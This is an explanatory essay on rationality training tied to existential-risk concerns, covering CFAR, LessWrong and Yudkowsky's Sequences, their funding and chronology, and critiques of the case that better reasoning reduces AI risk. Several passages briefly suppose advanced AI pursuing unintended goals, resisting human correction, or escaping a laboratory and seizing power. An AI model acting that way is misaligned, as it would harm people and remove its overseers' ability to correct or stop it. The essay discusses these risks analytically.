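# Rationality training motivated by existential risk: purposes, content and criticism

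## The people, organisations and ideas involved

Since the mid-2000s, a loose network of writers and teachers, most of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, has tried to teach people to reason better. Many of them began because they thought advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity and that clearer thinking would help prevent it. They published essays, opened the discussion site LessWrong, held summer programmes for students and, in 2012, founded a nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), to teach in person.

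A CFAR workshop lasts about four and a half days and brings together some 25 participants, who live on site and spend much of each day in class. In January 2026, at a ranch near Austin, Texas, each class had six to ten students and one instructor. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* prefers the sessions that began with about 20 minutes of practical examples, followed by about 40 minutes of practice in pairs with a worksheet. Several of CFAR's standard classes concern planning. One long-standing exercise is jokingly named Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law. As LessWrong describes it, participants make a plan, then imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed. If that would shock them, they stop. If not, they picture the most likely cause of the failure, change the plan to guard against it, and repeat. For example, someone who plans to submit a grant application on Friday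 might realise that failure wouldn't be a surprise, because a co-author always answers late, and so decide to write to the co-author on Monday.

A class like that has no visible connection with AI, but a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, according to *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) by Anna Salamon, a co-founder who led the organisation for much of its history. They gave because CFAR found recruits for AI safety organisations, or because they expected it to help with the problem in some other way. Workshops in those years cost $3,900 a head, and a significant part of the fees came from followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good. Salamon thinks they were more willing to pay this because they had heard the workshops would make them better at doing good.

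### Rationality, bias and existential risk

The word "rationality" covers two abilities here. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that match the evidence, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that achieve one's goals. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes LessWrong as a site for improving both. A person can be good at one and bad at the other, for example by forecasting elections very well but failing to finish a tax return. Neither has much to do with rationalism in philosophy, the doctrine that reason rather than experience is the main source of knowledge.

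A cognitive bias is an error of judgment that people make in a consistent direction. One example is the planning fallacy, which Murphyjitsu is meant to counter. People expect their projects to finish sooner than similar past projects did, even when they remember the earlier delays. Students who expected to complete their assignments ten days before a deadline completed them one day before it. When researchers asked the same students when they had finished such work in the past, they answered "one day before deadline".

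An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are common candidates, but the people in this history worried mostly about AI. They reasoned that AI systems able to outperform people at most intellectual work might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might then be unable to correct or stop them. AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making such systems pursue intended goals. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come and what research would help.

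Members of the network's founding circle also had this disagreement. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long written debate about the future of AI in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, and Hanson thought this unlikely. At the time, they were the two main writers on the same blog.

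### Ties between the organisations

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, who left school after the eighth grade and is mostly self-taught, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the network. MIRI, originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research on AI safety. In its early years Yudkowsky also took part in SL4, a mailing list about future technology, where other members' reasoning often exasperated him. According to LessWrong's site history, after a period of direct research that went more slowly than he had hoped, he turned to teaching the skills he thought such research required.

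He first did this on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson that began in November 2006. His essays there, written as linked series, became the core of what readers call the Sequences. MIRI published an edited version in 2015 as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In early 2009 Yudkowsky used the essays as the initial content of LessWrong, a community blog where readers could publish and vote, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

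At its peak LessWrong had over 15,000 page views a day. Activity fell from about 2013, as many regular writers moved to their own blogs or into the growing Bay Area scene. Yudkowsky's attention also moved elsewhere, to AI research according to the site's own history, or to fan fiction according to the EA Forum's account. A full-time team relaunched the site in 2017 and in 2021 became Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs other projects for the same community.

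CFAR grew out of MIRI, where Salamon had worked since 2008. She estimates that perhaps twenty people in the world worked on AI risk at that time, putting in the hours of about five full-time jobs. In 2011 she volunteered to find out how to help people think more clearly about the subject. The first trial ran for a week that summer and was called "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith founded CFAR in 2012; Yudkowsky had suggested that Salamon take it on. Galef was president until the end of 2016, when Salamon succeeded her.

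The early curriculum relied heavily on the Sequences. CFAR admitted in its 2013 fundraising appeal that its initial workshops had worked only for people who had already read them. A CFAR instructor quoted the appeal in a 2019 question-and-answer session on LessWrong, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*. By the time of the appeal, CFAR was also reporting satisfied participants who had not read the Sequences, including a police officer and a Spanish teacher.

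MIRI provided CFAR's original funding and shared an office with it, according to a *New York Times* article by the journalist Jennifer Kahn, excerpted in Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016). Kahn also reported that Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, had begun paying for mathematics and science students to attend CFAR's workshops. At the workshop she visited, 36 participants, six staff and six volunteers stayed in one house, some on mattresses on the floor.

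The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, also begun by Rice, lists six later, larger grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, between May 2016 and February 2020. They total about $3.6 million, including about $1.2 million for summer programmes for younger students and related activities. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, so by then the research institute and the teaching organisation shared a major funder.

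The rationalist community is the social network that grew up around the Sequences, LessWrong and CFAR. It has no membership list, and much of it is online. Much of the rest is in the Bay Area, where some members share houses; one participant Kahn met had recently moved into a house where everyone was a "practicing rationalist". Members tend to believe that human judgment errs in predictable ways, that people can learn to err less, and that AI is among the most important subjects to be right about. Plenty of people accept only some of these premises. Hanson did not share Yudkowsky's picture of AI, and many workshop participants came for help with a career or a relationship. The community shares people and donors with effective altruism, but effective altruists also work on global poverty and animal welfare, and many have never read the Sequences.

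### Chronology

Most of the dates up to 2020 in the table below come from Rice's two timelines. The later dates come from CFAR's website, its *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, a notice that Davis_Kingsley and pregreene posted in June 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins; Yudkowsky writes the essays of the Sequences between then and 2009 |
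| February–March 2009 | LessWrong goes live in a test version on 26 February and opens to outside posts in early March |
| May–August 2011 | Two trial camps take place, one of a week and one that runs from mid-June into August |
| 2012 | CFAR starts work in January; MIRI announces its name in May |
| December 2016 | Salamon announces that CFAR will focus on AI safety |
| June 2020 | CFAR announces a sabbatical during the COVID-19 pandemic; regular workshops end |
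| Autumn 2022 | CFAR holds four experimental workshops in Czechia |
| November 2025 | Workshops return with a first pilot in California |
| January 2026 | A second pilot takes place near Austin |
| 30 September–4 October 2026 | Dates set for a further workshop in the Bay Area |

Most of the activity took place between 2012 and 2020. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), Salamon counts about sixty CFAR retreats of four days or more in that period, and about 1,900 guests in total at such programmes. That is roughly 32 guests per retreat, if the two figures cover the same events. Some retreats were mainline workshops, CFAR's name for its general course, and others were special programmes on AI safety.

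As of October 2026, the organisation is much smaller. Its instructors work very part-time. For the two pilots, it charged between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income and offered financial aid to some. Salamon says it no longer designs its work to recruit people for AI safety.

### Researchers, advocates and the public

Some of the people who hoped that such training would lower the risk from AI wanted it to produce a small number of technical AI safety researchers with strong skills in mathematics or computer science. CFAR ran a three-week summer fellows programme for MIRI in July 2015 with this aim. From 2018 the two organisations held workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which Salamon described in her 2022 essay *Comment reply* as partly a recruiting aid for MIRI.

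Training can also produce advocates and donors, who do no research but pay for it, organise it or persuade others that it matters. Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, brought MIRI a few donors. He published it in instalments from 2010 to 2015 and used it to illustrate ideas from the Sequences. When MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the organisation, four named the novel.

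The broadest hope was that large numbers of people would weigh evidence better on any subject, whether or not they ever thought about AI. LessWrong users call this "raising the sanity waterline". The free material, including the Sequences and the handbook of CFAR's techniques, is best suited to this aim, along with Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*, which she started while at CFAR.

Each product needs its own test. If a workshop makes a police officer better at planning, that counts towards a more reasonable public but is almost no evidence about the supply of alignment researchers. A summer school might send five mathematicians to MIRI just by introducing them to the staff, without improving anyone's reasoning. Advocates are the hardest to assess, since their number could rise because people reasoned their way to a correct conclusion or because somebody talked them into it.

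CFAR prioritised the narrower groups. In the 2025 post, Salamon recalls that the participants she used to think most worth attention and a second invitation were mostly those who might do good AI safety work and those likely to donate, organise other alumni or spread the community's culture. In the discussion below *Comment reply*, she wrote that CFAR had always focused on fairly small sets of people who might greatly benefit the world, and had never seriously planned to change the thinking of millions.

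Many supporters believed otherwise. Another commenter there quoted a donor to the 2015 fundraiser who had just given a second $100 and wrote, "Let's raise that sanity waterline!" Salamon conceded that CFAR should have chosen a clearer name and written clearer appeals. She did not think the vagueness was an accident, because people had seemed to like CFAR more and give it more money when it sounded as if it would do everything.

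## Why better reasoning was expected to reduce AI risk

Yudkowsky's essays and interviews from 2006 to 2011 contain an argument in four steps:

1. People misjudge the risk from AI because they make identifiable errors of reasoning.
2. The problem needs people who reason unusually well.
3. Teachers can pass that kind of reasoning on.
4. People who learn it will see how much the problem matters, and will help.

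A school can't do much about AI risk if any of these assumptions is badly wrong. If nobody can teach better reasoning, the school can't help, however poorly people judge the risk. If students learn to reason better but draw other conclusions, they will work on other problems, such as malaria.

### From a mailing list to the Sequences

Yudkowsky spent several years trying to persuade people directly before he began to teach. According to LessWrong's site history, he first tried to teach Bayes' theorem to the members of SL4, whose reasoning exasperated him. He failed, and mostly stopped posting there so he could do AI safety research himself.

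A person can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. The formula is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards. Suppose one machine part in a hundred is faulty, and a test flags 90% of faulty parts but also 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 parts, the test will flag 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. A flagged part therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being faulty, or about 8%. People who forget how rare the faults are will guess a much higher probability.

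When that research went slowly, he turned to teaching. According to the site history, he wanted to create a lasting culture that would keep producing AI safety researchers. His own statements are more about winning supporters. In 2011 he told an interviewer that he had spent a few years trying to get other people involved, and had then realised he would have to explain the basics before anyone could follow the advanced arguments. He joked that AI research could not compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience knew about three ideas: scope insensitivity (the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims), the affect heuristic (judging a thing by whether it feels good or bad) and marginal expected utility (the good that one more dollar or hour would do on average).

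These two aims call for different lessons, because a donor has to compare causes while a researcher has to make progress on a problem that nobody yet knows how to state properly. Yudkowsky expected one set of essays to serve both aims.

Yudkowsky also told the interviewer that MIRI had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics. That is weak evidence for the argument, because the essays were also publicity. On *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, he recalled writing daily from August 2007 through May 2009 for a blog with around a quarter of a million page views a month. An institute whose best-known employee has that much exposure might well grow even if no readers learned to reason better. He treated the teaching as a detour, and planned to finish a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year and then return to the theory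 of self-modifying AI systems.

### Errors in judging catastrophic risk

Before the daily essays began, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for an academic book on global catastrophes. In it, he reviewed many experiments on human judgment and considered what each implied for disasters that could end humanity.

Some of the experiments suggest that people will think too little about extinction. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. Residents of flood plains, for example, turn down heavily subsidised insurance and seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so Yudkowsky thought people might underestimate the chance of one.

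People also respond weakly to the size of a disaster. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people would pay only four times as much to prevent deaths when the stated number was 600 times as high. Yudkowsky thought the response to extinction was even worse, because people who would never hurt a child hear about it and remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

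People overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent events each have a probability of 90%, the chance of all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The second calculation applies to extinction, because any one of several causes would be enough.

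Yudkowsky used himself as an example of the affect heuristic. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After working through the details, he still expected the benefits but now thought that the more powerful technologies carried the more difficult risks. Similarly, in experiments, people who hear that a technology has large benefits lower their estimate of its risks, even if that information has no bearing on the risks.

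But several of these errors would make people worry too much. Adding detail to a story often makes it seem more probable, although each added detail can only make it less so. In one experiment, business students bound for Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for the same insurance on the entire trip. The same mistake should make a vivid story about a machine that escapes from a laboratory and seizes power seem more probable than it is. Yudkowsky himself complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Overconfidence affects people on every side of the debate. In one study, people who gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right were right only 90% of the time.

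The experiments Yudkowsky described are good evidence that people judge such risks unreliably, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate them. None of the experiments tested beliefs about AI. To show that people underestimate AI risk in particular, he needed a separate argument that the risk is large, which his chapter left to a companion piece in the same book.

Critics also doubted whether some of the errors were errors. Yudkowsky posted his section on the added-detail mistake, or conjunction fallacy, to SL4, where Loosemore disputed it at length (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, 2006). When Yudkowsky spoke about the same research at a New York conference three years later, The New Atlantis (2009) called it a ridiculous example because a plausible story isn't the same as a probable one. On this view, the participants understood the question differently.

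The chapter answers that objection well with an experiment in which students chose a bet and were not asked how plausible anything was. Psychologists offered 125 students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, so it is always the worse bet, but 65% of the students chose it, apparently because it had more green in it.

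### A problem that gives little feedback

People with ordinary habits of thought have solved many hard problems. In the March 2009 essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky observed that some Nobel laureates are religious, naming the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann. He took this as a sign that eminent scientists can lack what he considered the fundamentals of reasoning. But the example also counts against him, since both men did superb technical work without those fundamentals. A critic could reasonably conclude that AI safety needs talented specialists, and that their views on other subjects don't matter.

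Yudkowsky replied in several texts that AI safety researchers would have their mistakes corrected less often than, for example, chemists, who usually find out from an experiment when an idea is wrong. He wrote in 2008 that he did not expect to learn whether he had succeeded for at least another ten years. In the chapter on biases, he pointed out that anyone who reads a paper claiming that some catastrophe is impossible has to trust that its authors looked equally hard for errors on both sides. Mathematics doesn't remove this problem. In the 2011 interview, he guessed that 95% of the difficulty in his field would lie in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, rather than in proving it. He admitted that a colleague had once proved in 30 seconds a result he had spent an hour failing to prove.

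He also thought that most researchers avoid problems of this kind because important and confusing questions are unlikely to lead to a publication in the next three months, and the confusion around them damages the reputation of anyone who works on them. A person would need some independence of mind even to start working on them.

His interviewer, a mathematician, raised the related worry that if cautious people stay away from dangerous research, the people who build powerful AI will be less cautious than average and may underestimate its dangers. If that is right, good judgment matters most among the people building AI systems, who have no particular reason to enrol in a course on rationality.

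Yudkowsky mostly argued that better reasoning leads to concern about AI, but in *Something to Protect* (2008) he claimed that people become better reasoners because they already care about something more than they care about being rational. Someone with a lot at stake will drop a respected method when it fails, while someone who mainly wants to be seen as rational may cling to it.

Yudkowsky's readers discussed a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Yudkowsky favoured the gamble because it saves 450 lives on average. One reader worried that he would be blamed if he gambled and lost, because most people would judge him by intuition rather than arithmetic. Yudkowsky replied that this worry would not slow down anyone protecting something far more important than other people's opinion.

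Another reader thought this a terrible idea, arguing that people with a beloved cause abandon reason as soon as it threatens the cause. A third replied that protecting anything in the real world requires accurate beliefs about it. Commitment can have either effect. A parent with a sick child may read the medical evidence carefully or may believe a quack. The essay therefore gives a reason to expect effort from committed people, but little reason to expect them to put that effort into finding the truth. One reader who had nothing desperately important to him asked if he was doomed. Yudkowsky said he couldn't answer from experience, because his own cause "just fell into my lap".

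### The missing school

The essay after *Raising the Sanity Waterline* in the published book is about whether anyone can teach rationality. Yudkowsky asked why the world has martial arts schools but no "rationality dojos". Part of his answer was that a punch is much easier to verify than a good thought. He also thought that people go to martial arts schools because they already believe in a systematic art of fighting that will make them visibly more formidable. Few people believe in a similar art of thinking, so nobody builds schools to teach it.

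Yudkowsky had long felt that there ought to be a discipline whose students would become noticeably more competent, but he presented this belief as a hunch. He admitted that he did not see such a discipline, though he saw hints of one in the writing of a few senior psychologists.

His own 2006 chapter gave reason for doubt. In one experiment, people judged whether a city had been negligent in failing to prevent a flood. About a quarter said yes when they knew only what the city had known beforehand. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% said yes, and an explicit warning against hindsight reduced this only to 56%. Offering people money or telling them to take care did little or nothing to reduce several other errors.

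Some knowledge may even do harm. Yudkowsky described research on political arguments in which better-informed students were more prone to biased reasoning because they had more ammunition against whatever they disliked. He warned readers that by teaching them another bias to accuse people of, he might have made them slower to change their minds. This is a more serious problem for the argument about AI risk than a course with no effect, because students might leave better at defending whatever view of AI they arrived with.

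### Three reasons to teach

Yudkowsky gave different reasons for teaching in different essays, and a teacher who took one of them seriously would sometimes act against another.

*Raising the Sanity Waterline* argues for teaching rationality so that people everywhere have fewer false beliefs. Yudkowsky, an atheist, compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine. He argued that removing the canary doesn't clear the gas, and that if religion vanished tomorrow, the habits of thought that made it possible would remain. He proposed a thought experiment in which a teacher gives a course in general methods of reasoning without mentioning or hinting at religion. Even a slight argument against religion would void the experiment. Five years later, researchers count how many students have lost their faith, compared with a control group.

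The same design, applied to AI instead of religion, would test whether better reasoning alone leads people to worry about AI. A course that includes a class on AI safety could not show this, even if many of its students later joined MIRI, because the class itself might have caused their concern.

Yudkowsky was more openly strategic in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He wrote that LessWrong had a "not-so-hidden agenda", because many causes need people to reason slightly better than usual before they will support them. His examples included atheism and marijuana legalisation, and he called MIRI an extreme case. He argued that if each cause taught some general rationality, each would lose some of its students to the others and gain some of theirs. He accepted that many of the people he taught would never care about his project.

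Under this arrangement, supporters of each cause would have to stop insisting, in most settings, that theirs was the best. Yudkowsky thought such claims backfired because they invite comparison with every other good deed and raise the burden of proof. He had heard that the X-Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical feats, did very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do, while another organisation had no success telling them about the best thing they could do. He also denied that causes compete for a fixed pot of money, since people give from several mental accounts and may give more in total when they hear about another cause. If a group took supporters from the common effort and never mentioned the other causes, the shared websites could stop listing it.

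This is in tension with what Yudkowsky told an interviewer two years later. He said then that people needed to learn about scope insensitivity and expected utility to see why AI research was a better choice than a more appealing charity. That is the kind of argument about causes he had asked people to keep out of most discussions. *Something to Protect* differs from both. When a reader wrote that he desperately wanted to believe true things, Yudkowsky asked whether that was really what he wanted most in all the world.

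Teachers with different reasons for offering the course would judge some results differently. If a student finishes it, thinks clearly about AI and decides to campaign for changes in drug law, that should satisfy a teacher who wants fewer false beliefs or one who wants many causes to gain. A teacher who hoped for help with AI will not get it from this student.

Some readers suspected from the start that the essays' real purpose was recruitment. One commented under *Something to Protect* that they seemed designed to attract libertarians and people who wanted to live for a very long time, and to make everyone else look sentimental. Another couldn't see what Yudkowsky had at stake. Yudkowsky referred that reader to his website and explained that naming his cause in the essay would have turned it into "overt propaganda".

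### The topic ban of 2009

Yudkowsky did the same with the new site. On 9 February 2009, he announced a break of about two months from discussing the singularity on Overcoming Bias. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people start to change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the result. The announcement came soon after his long debate with Hanson, and he said the blog had focused too much on the subject and not enough on rationality in the previous couple of months.

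LessWrong opened later that month under the same rule. According to its wiki, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until the end of April 2009. Users started calling the topics "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and MIRI "The Institute that Must Not be Named". LessWrong's *2009 Articles*, an index of that year's essays, puts the first label on Yudkowsky's own introduction to the site.

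The ban gave the site about two months to become a place for discussing rationality before its founder's main interest, AI, could take over. Newcomers who thought talk of superhuman machines was absurd could read something else first. But the ban only postponed the subject and did not commit the site to neutrality. Readers knew the subject would return in May, and the essays already on the site had a good deal to do with AI.

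### Whether people need training to see the problem

Salamon later recalled that she had wanted Bayes' theorem in CFAR's curriculum partly because she thought people needed it, or would at least find it helpful, to follow the argument about AI risk. One LessWrong reader disagreed, writing that the argument wasn't complicated and needed no philosophical background. Some fifteen years earlier, when he knew nothing of Bayes, a short story about postage stamps had convinced him that everyone would die quite soon.

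He had met rather dim people who grasped it at once, and very clever people who couldn't find a flaw in it but still didn't take it seriously. He attributed the difference to a reluctance to act on abstract ideas, or a need to see other people believe something first. He thought his own immunity to peer pressure might be closer to a malformation of the brain than to a skill. If so, it would make more sense to look for "already existing correct contrarians" than to try to turn normal people into them.

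In the same discussion, Salamon told another commenter that CFAR had for most of its history treated rationality as an individual skill, when much of it consists of resisting pressure from groups. Some people had argued this at the time, she wrote, but she hadn't been clear what to do about it.

The postage-stamp reader's case is a poor guide to recruitment. He reported being convinced just as instantly about overpopulation, asteroids, animal suffering, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics and several other alarming or startling ideas. Someone who is quickly convinced by every such argument will also be convinced by the bad ones, and a search for contrarians would find many people like that. To pick out the contrarians who are correct, a recruiter must already know which conclusions are correct or be able to test how people reason. If training works, it might help by teaching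 people to tell sound alarming arguments from unsound ones.

He and Yudkowsky were also talking about different conclusions. A reader can learn from a short story that a powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous. Concluding that this danger deserves one's money or career ahead of every other problem is harder, because that depends on how likely the danger is, how soon it might come and whether anything one does will help. Yudkowsky's remark about kittens concerned this second conclusion, and some practice with probabilities and large numbers seems useful for judging it.

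But practice with probabilities can also lead people away from the conclusion. Hanson helped to start the blog where Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences and knew the research on bias at least as well as most of its readers, yet he rejected Yudkowsky's account of a single AI that rapidly overtakes the world. MIRI published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also debated Yudkowsky and considered the questions important. But in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he made the case for concern depend on whether the singularity was near and whether anyone could predictably affect it by acting now. A lesson on scope insensitivity would not settle either question.

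Yudkowsky had said that he didn't mind if his students chose other causes. That answers people who share his view of the facts but have different priorities, not Hanson, who disagreed about the facts. One LessWrong user argued that the site should "listen to the people who have read Less Wrong and disagree", and the four-step argument gives him some support. If the essays do make people better at judging evidence, then disagreement from readers who have studied them and still find the case for AI risk weak is a reason to doubt that case. A teacher who takes such disagreement as proof that the student hasn't learned yet won't find out if the case is wrong.

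## What the Sequences teach and how AI risk shaped it

The book edition of the Sequences, *Rationality*, sorts more than 300 short essays into six books. Yudkowsky wrote the essays partly to bring people into AI safety and equip them for it, but only a minority are mainly about AI. In his review, *Rifts in Rationality*, James D. Miller describes one of the collection's questions as how to act rationally with a mind that evolution shaped for prehistoric life. Many of the essays would suit a course for doctors or detectives. In others, Yudkowsky's worry about AI determined which subjects he explained and how much he expected of a good reasoner.

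### Books one and two: evidence and self-deception

*Map and Territory*, the first book, mostly teaches general reasoning. Its main rule is that a belief should lead a person to expect particular observations. Two people might argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. If both expect a recorder left under the tree to pick up the crash, they agree about what happens in the forest.

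Yudkowsky applied the same rule to missing evidence. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one. Likewise, anyone who would worry more about AI after an accident should worry a little less after a year without one.

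The last part of the first book concerns explanations that explain nothing. Chemists once believed that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston. They could use this idea to explain any fire afterwards, but it helped them very little in predicting the next one. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky similarly criticised people who explain intelligence as an "emergent" product of neurons, meaning that it arises from many simple parts acting together. He suggested deleting the word, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence's predictions change. They don't, because everyone in the discussion already agreed that brains consist of neurons.

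This matters for AI because some people hoped that intelligence would emerge once a program became large or complicated enough. They might be right, but a builder who can say only that intelligence "emerged" doesn't know which features of the program produced it, and so can't say what goals the program will have.

The second book, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, is also general. It covers how people argue for conclusions they have already chosen. In *The Bottom Line*, the owner of a sealed box pays a clever arguer to persuade bidders that it contains a diamond. The arguer writes that conclusion at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with signs that support it. However convincing the page looks, the conclusion is only as reliable as the arguer's reason for choosing it, which was the fee. In his 2011 interview, Yudkowsky picked this as the idea he would most like to convey.

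Other essays in the book warn that any group with an unusual cause tends to become like a cult unless its members keep resisting the tendency. The book also gives advice on giving up a cherished belief. One technique is to leave a "line of retreat" by working out how one would cope if the unwelcome idea were true, before asking if it is. According to *The final book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of book six, Yudkowsky could rethink his theory of morality only after he had started to treat the design of a friendly AI as a contingency plan.

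### Book three: evolution and wishes

The third book, *The Machine in the Ghost*, serves both purposes. *Rationality* describes one of this book's three parts, on minds and goals in general, as strongly informed by Yudkowsky's work in AI.

Yudkowsky wrote about evolution at length because it produces complicated designs without anything like a human designer. *An Alien God* gives the example of foxes, which are good at catching rabbits, and rabbits, which are good at escaping foxes. A single designer with a single aim would hardly have wanted both. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, and genes that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits, without anyone planning the result. Evolution also can't start a design over, which is why the light-sensitive cells in the human eye sit behind the nerves that serve them.

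Yudkowsky's readers were likely to imagine such a process as kinder than it is, and he thought even biologists had done so. Some once expected animals to evolve to have fewer young when food was short, for the good of the group. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles from whichever groups had the smallest populations. The adults came to eat more of the eggs and larvae rather than show restraint. This kept populations small, as Wade's selection required, but someone expecting restraint would not have predicted it. A designer who sets a target for a powerful AI could be surprised in the same way.

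In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argued that a process that selects for one thing can create minds that want something else. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, but hardly anyone cares about copying genes. People care about food, friendship, music and many other things because those tastes once led their ancestors to have more surviving children. People even invented contraception, which works against spreading their genes. Yudkowsky also concluded that human values are too varied for a programmer to derive them all from one simple principle.

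In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time over and over until a condition set by its user comes true. The user's mother is inside a burning building. He asks for her to be far from its centre, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. Each correction leaves out something else he cares about. He wouldn't have to spell out all these conditions to a firefighter, who already shares most of his values. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it judges the results by everything the person values.

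The story shows well how a short instruction can go wrong when a powerful search carries it out. It is weaker evidence that nobody could convey the rest of what the user wants, because the Outcome Pump accepts only a condition and can't learn from examples or ask questions.

The rest of the book is general advice about words. Its best-known exercise is to "taboo" a disputed word and continue the discussion without it. If the two people arguing about the tree can't use the word "sound", one will talk about vibrations in the air and the other about what a listener experiences, and the argument ends.

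### The mammography problem

Yudkowsky's tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem* appears between the third and fourth books. Its main example is about breast cancer screening. Among women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The problem is to find the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

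Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. That makes 1,030 positive tests, and 80 of those women have cancer, which is 7.8%. The theorem gives the same answer:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

Only around 15% of doctors got this right in the studies Yudkowsky mentioned. Most answered between 70% and 80%, apparently because they ignored how rare the cancer was. When researchers stated the problem in numbers of women instead of percentages, 46% solved it.

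Odds make it easier to see how much the test contributes. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is about 8.3 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it (80% versus 9.6%), so the odds become 8.3 to 99, or about 1 to 12. The odds rise a lot, but they started very low.

A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.2%, since 20 of the 8,970 women with negative tests have cancer. The average of the two possible answers, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 1%:

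10.3% × 7.8% + 89.7% × 0.2% ≈ 1%

Nobody can expect in advance that a test will raise their estimate on average. Warren broke this rule when he treated both sabotage and its absence as evidence of a plot.

Yudkowsky explained why probability theory mattered for AI in another essay, *My Bayesian Enlightenment*. He had long thought of Bayes' theorem as a neat tool. Then he read a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who presented probability theory as a set of laws. Jaynes solved problems in several ways to show that legitimate methods always agreed, and when other people had reached a different answer, he found the step where they went wrong.

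The people Yudkowsky had met who wanted to build advanced AI had nothing comparable, and no two of them agreed on how to make an AI friendly. When someone said, "I don't see why this would fail", Yudkowsky thought this showed only the speaker's ignorance. He decided that his own designs were no better and threw them out. He could no longer imagine surviving an AI built from vague answers, and from then on he would accept a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that nothing else would work.

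Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to have Jaynes's standard of precision as well as the ability to revise a probability. Both are useful, but the screening example makes revising a probability look easier than it is for AI risk, because medical studies can supply all three numbers it needs, while no study can measure how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation.

A former LessWrong member raised a related objection in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. He argued that one should first ask how uncertain a calculated probability is. If it is too uncertain, the data support no conclusion, and one has to build models and test them. This is sound advice for a scientist who can wait, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria has to act on some estimate now, even a poor one.

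### Book four: quantum physics and reasoning ahead of experiment

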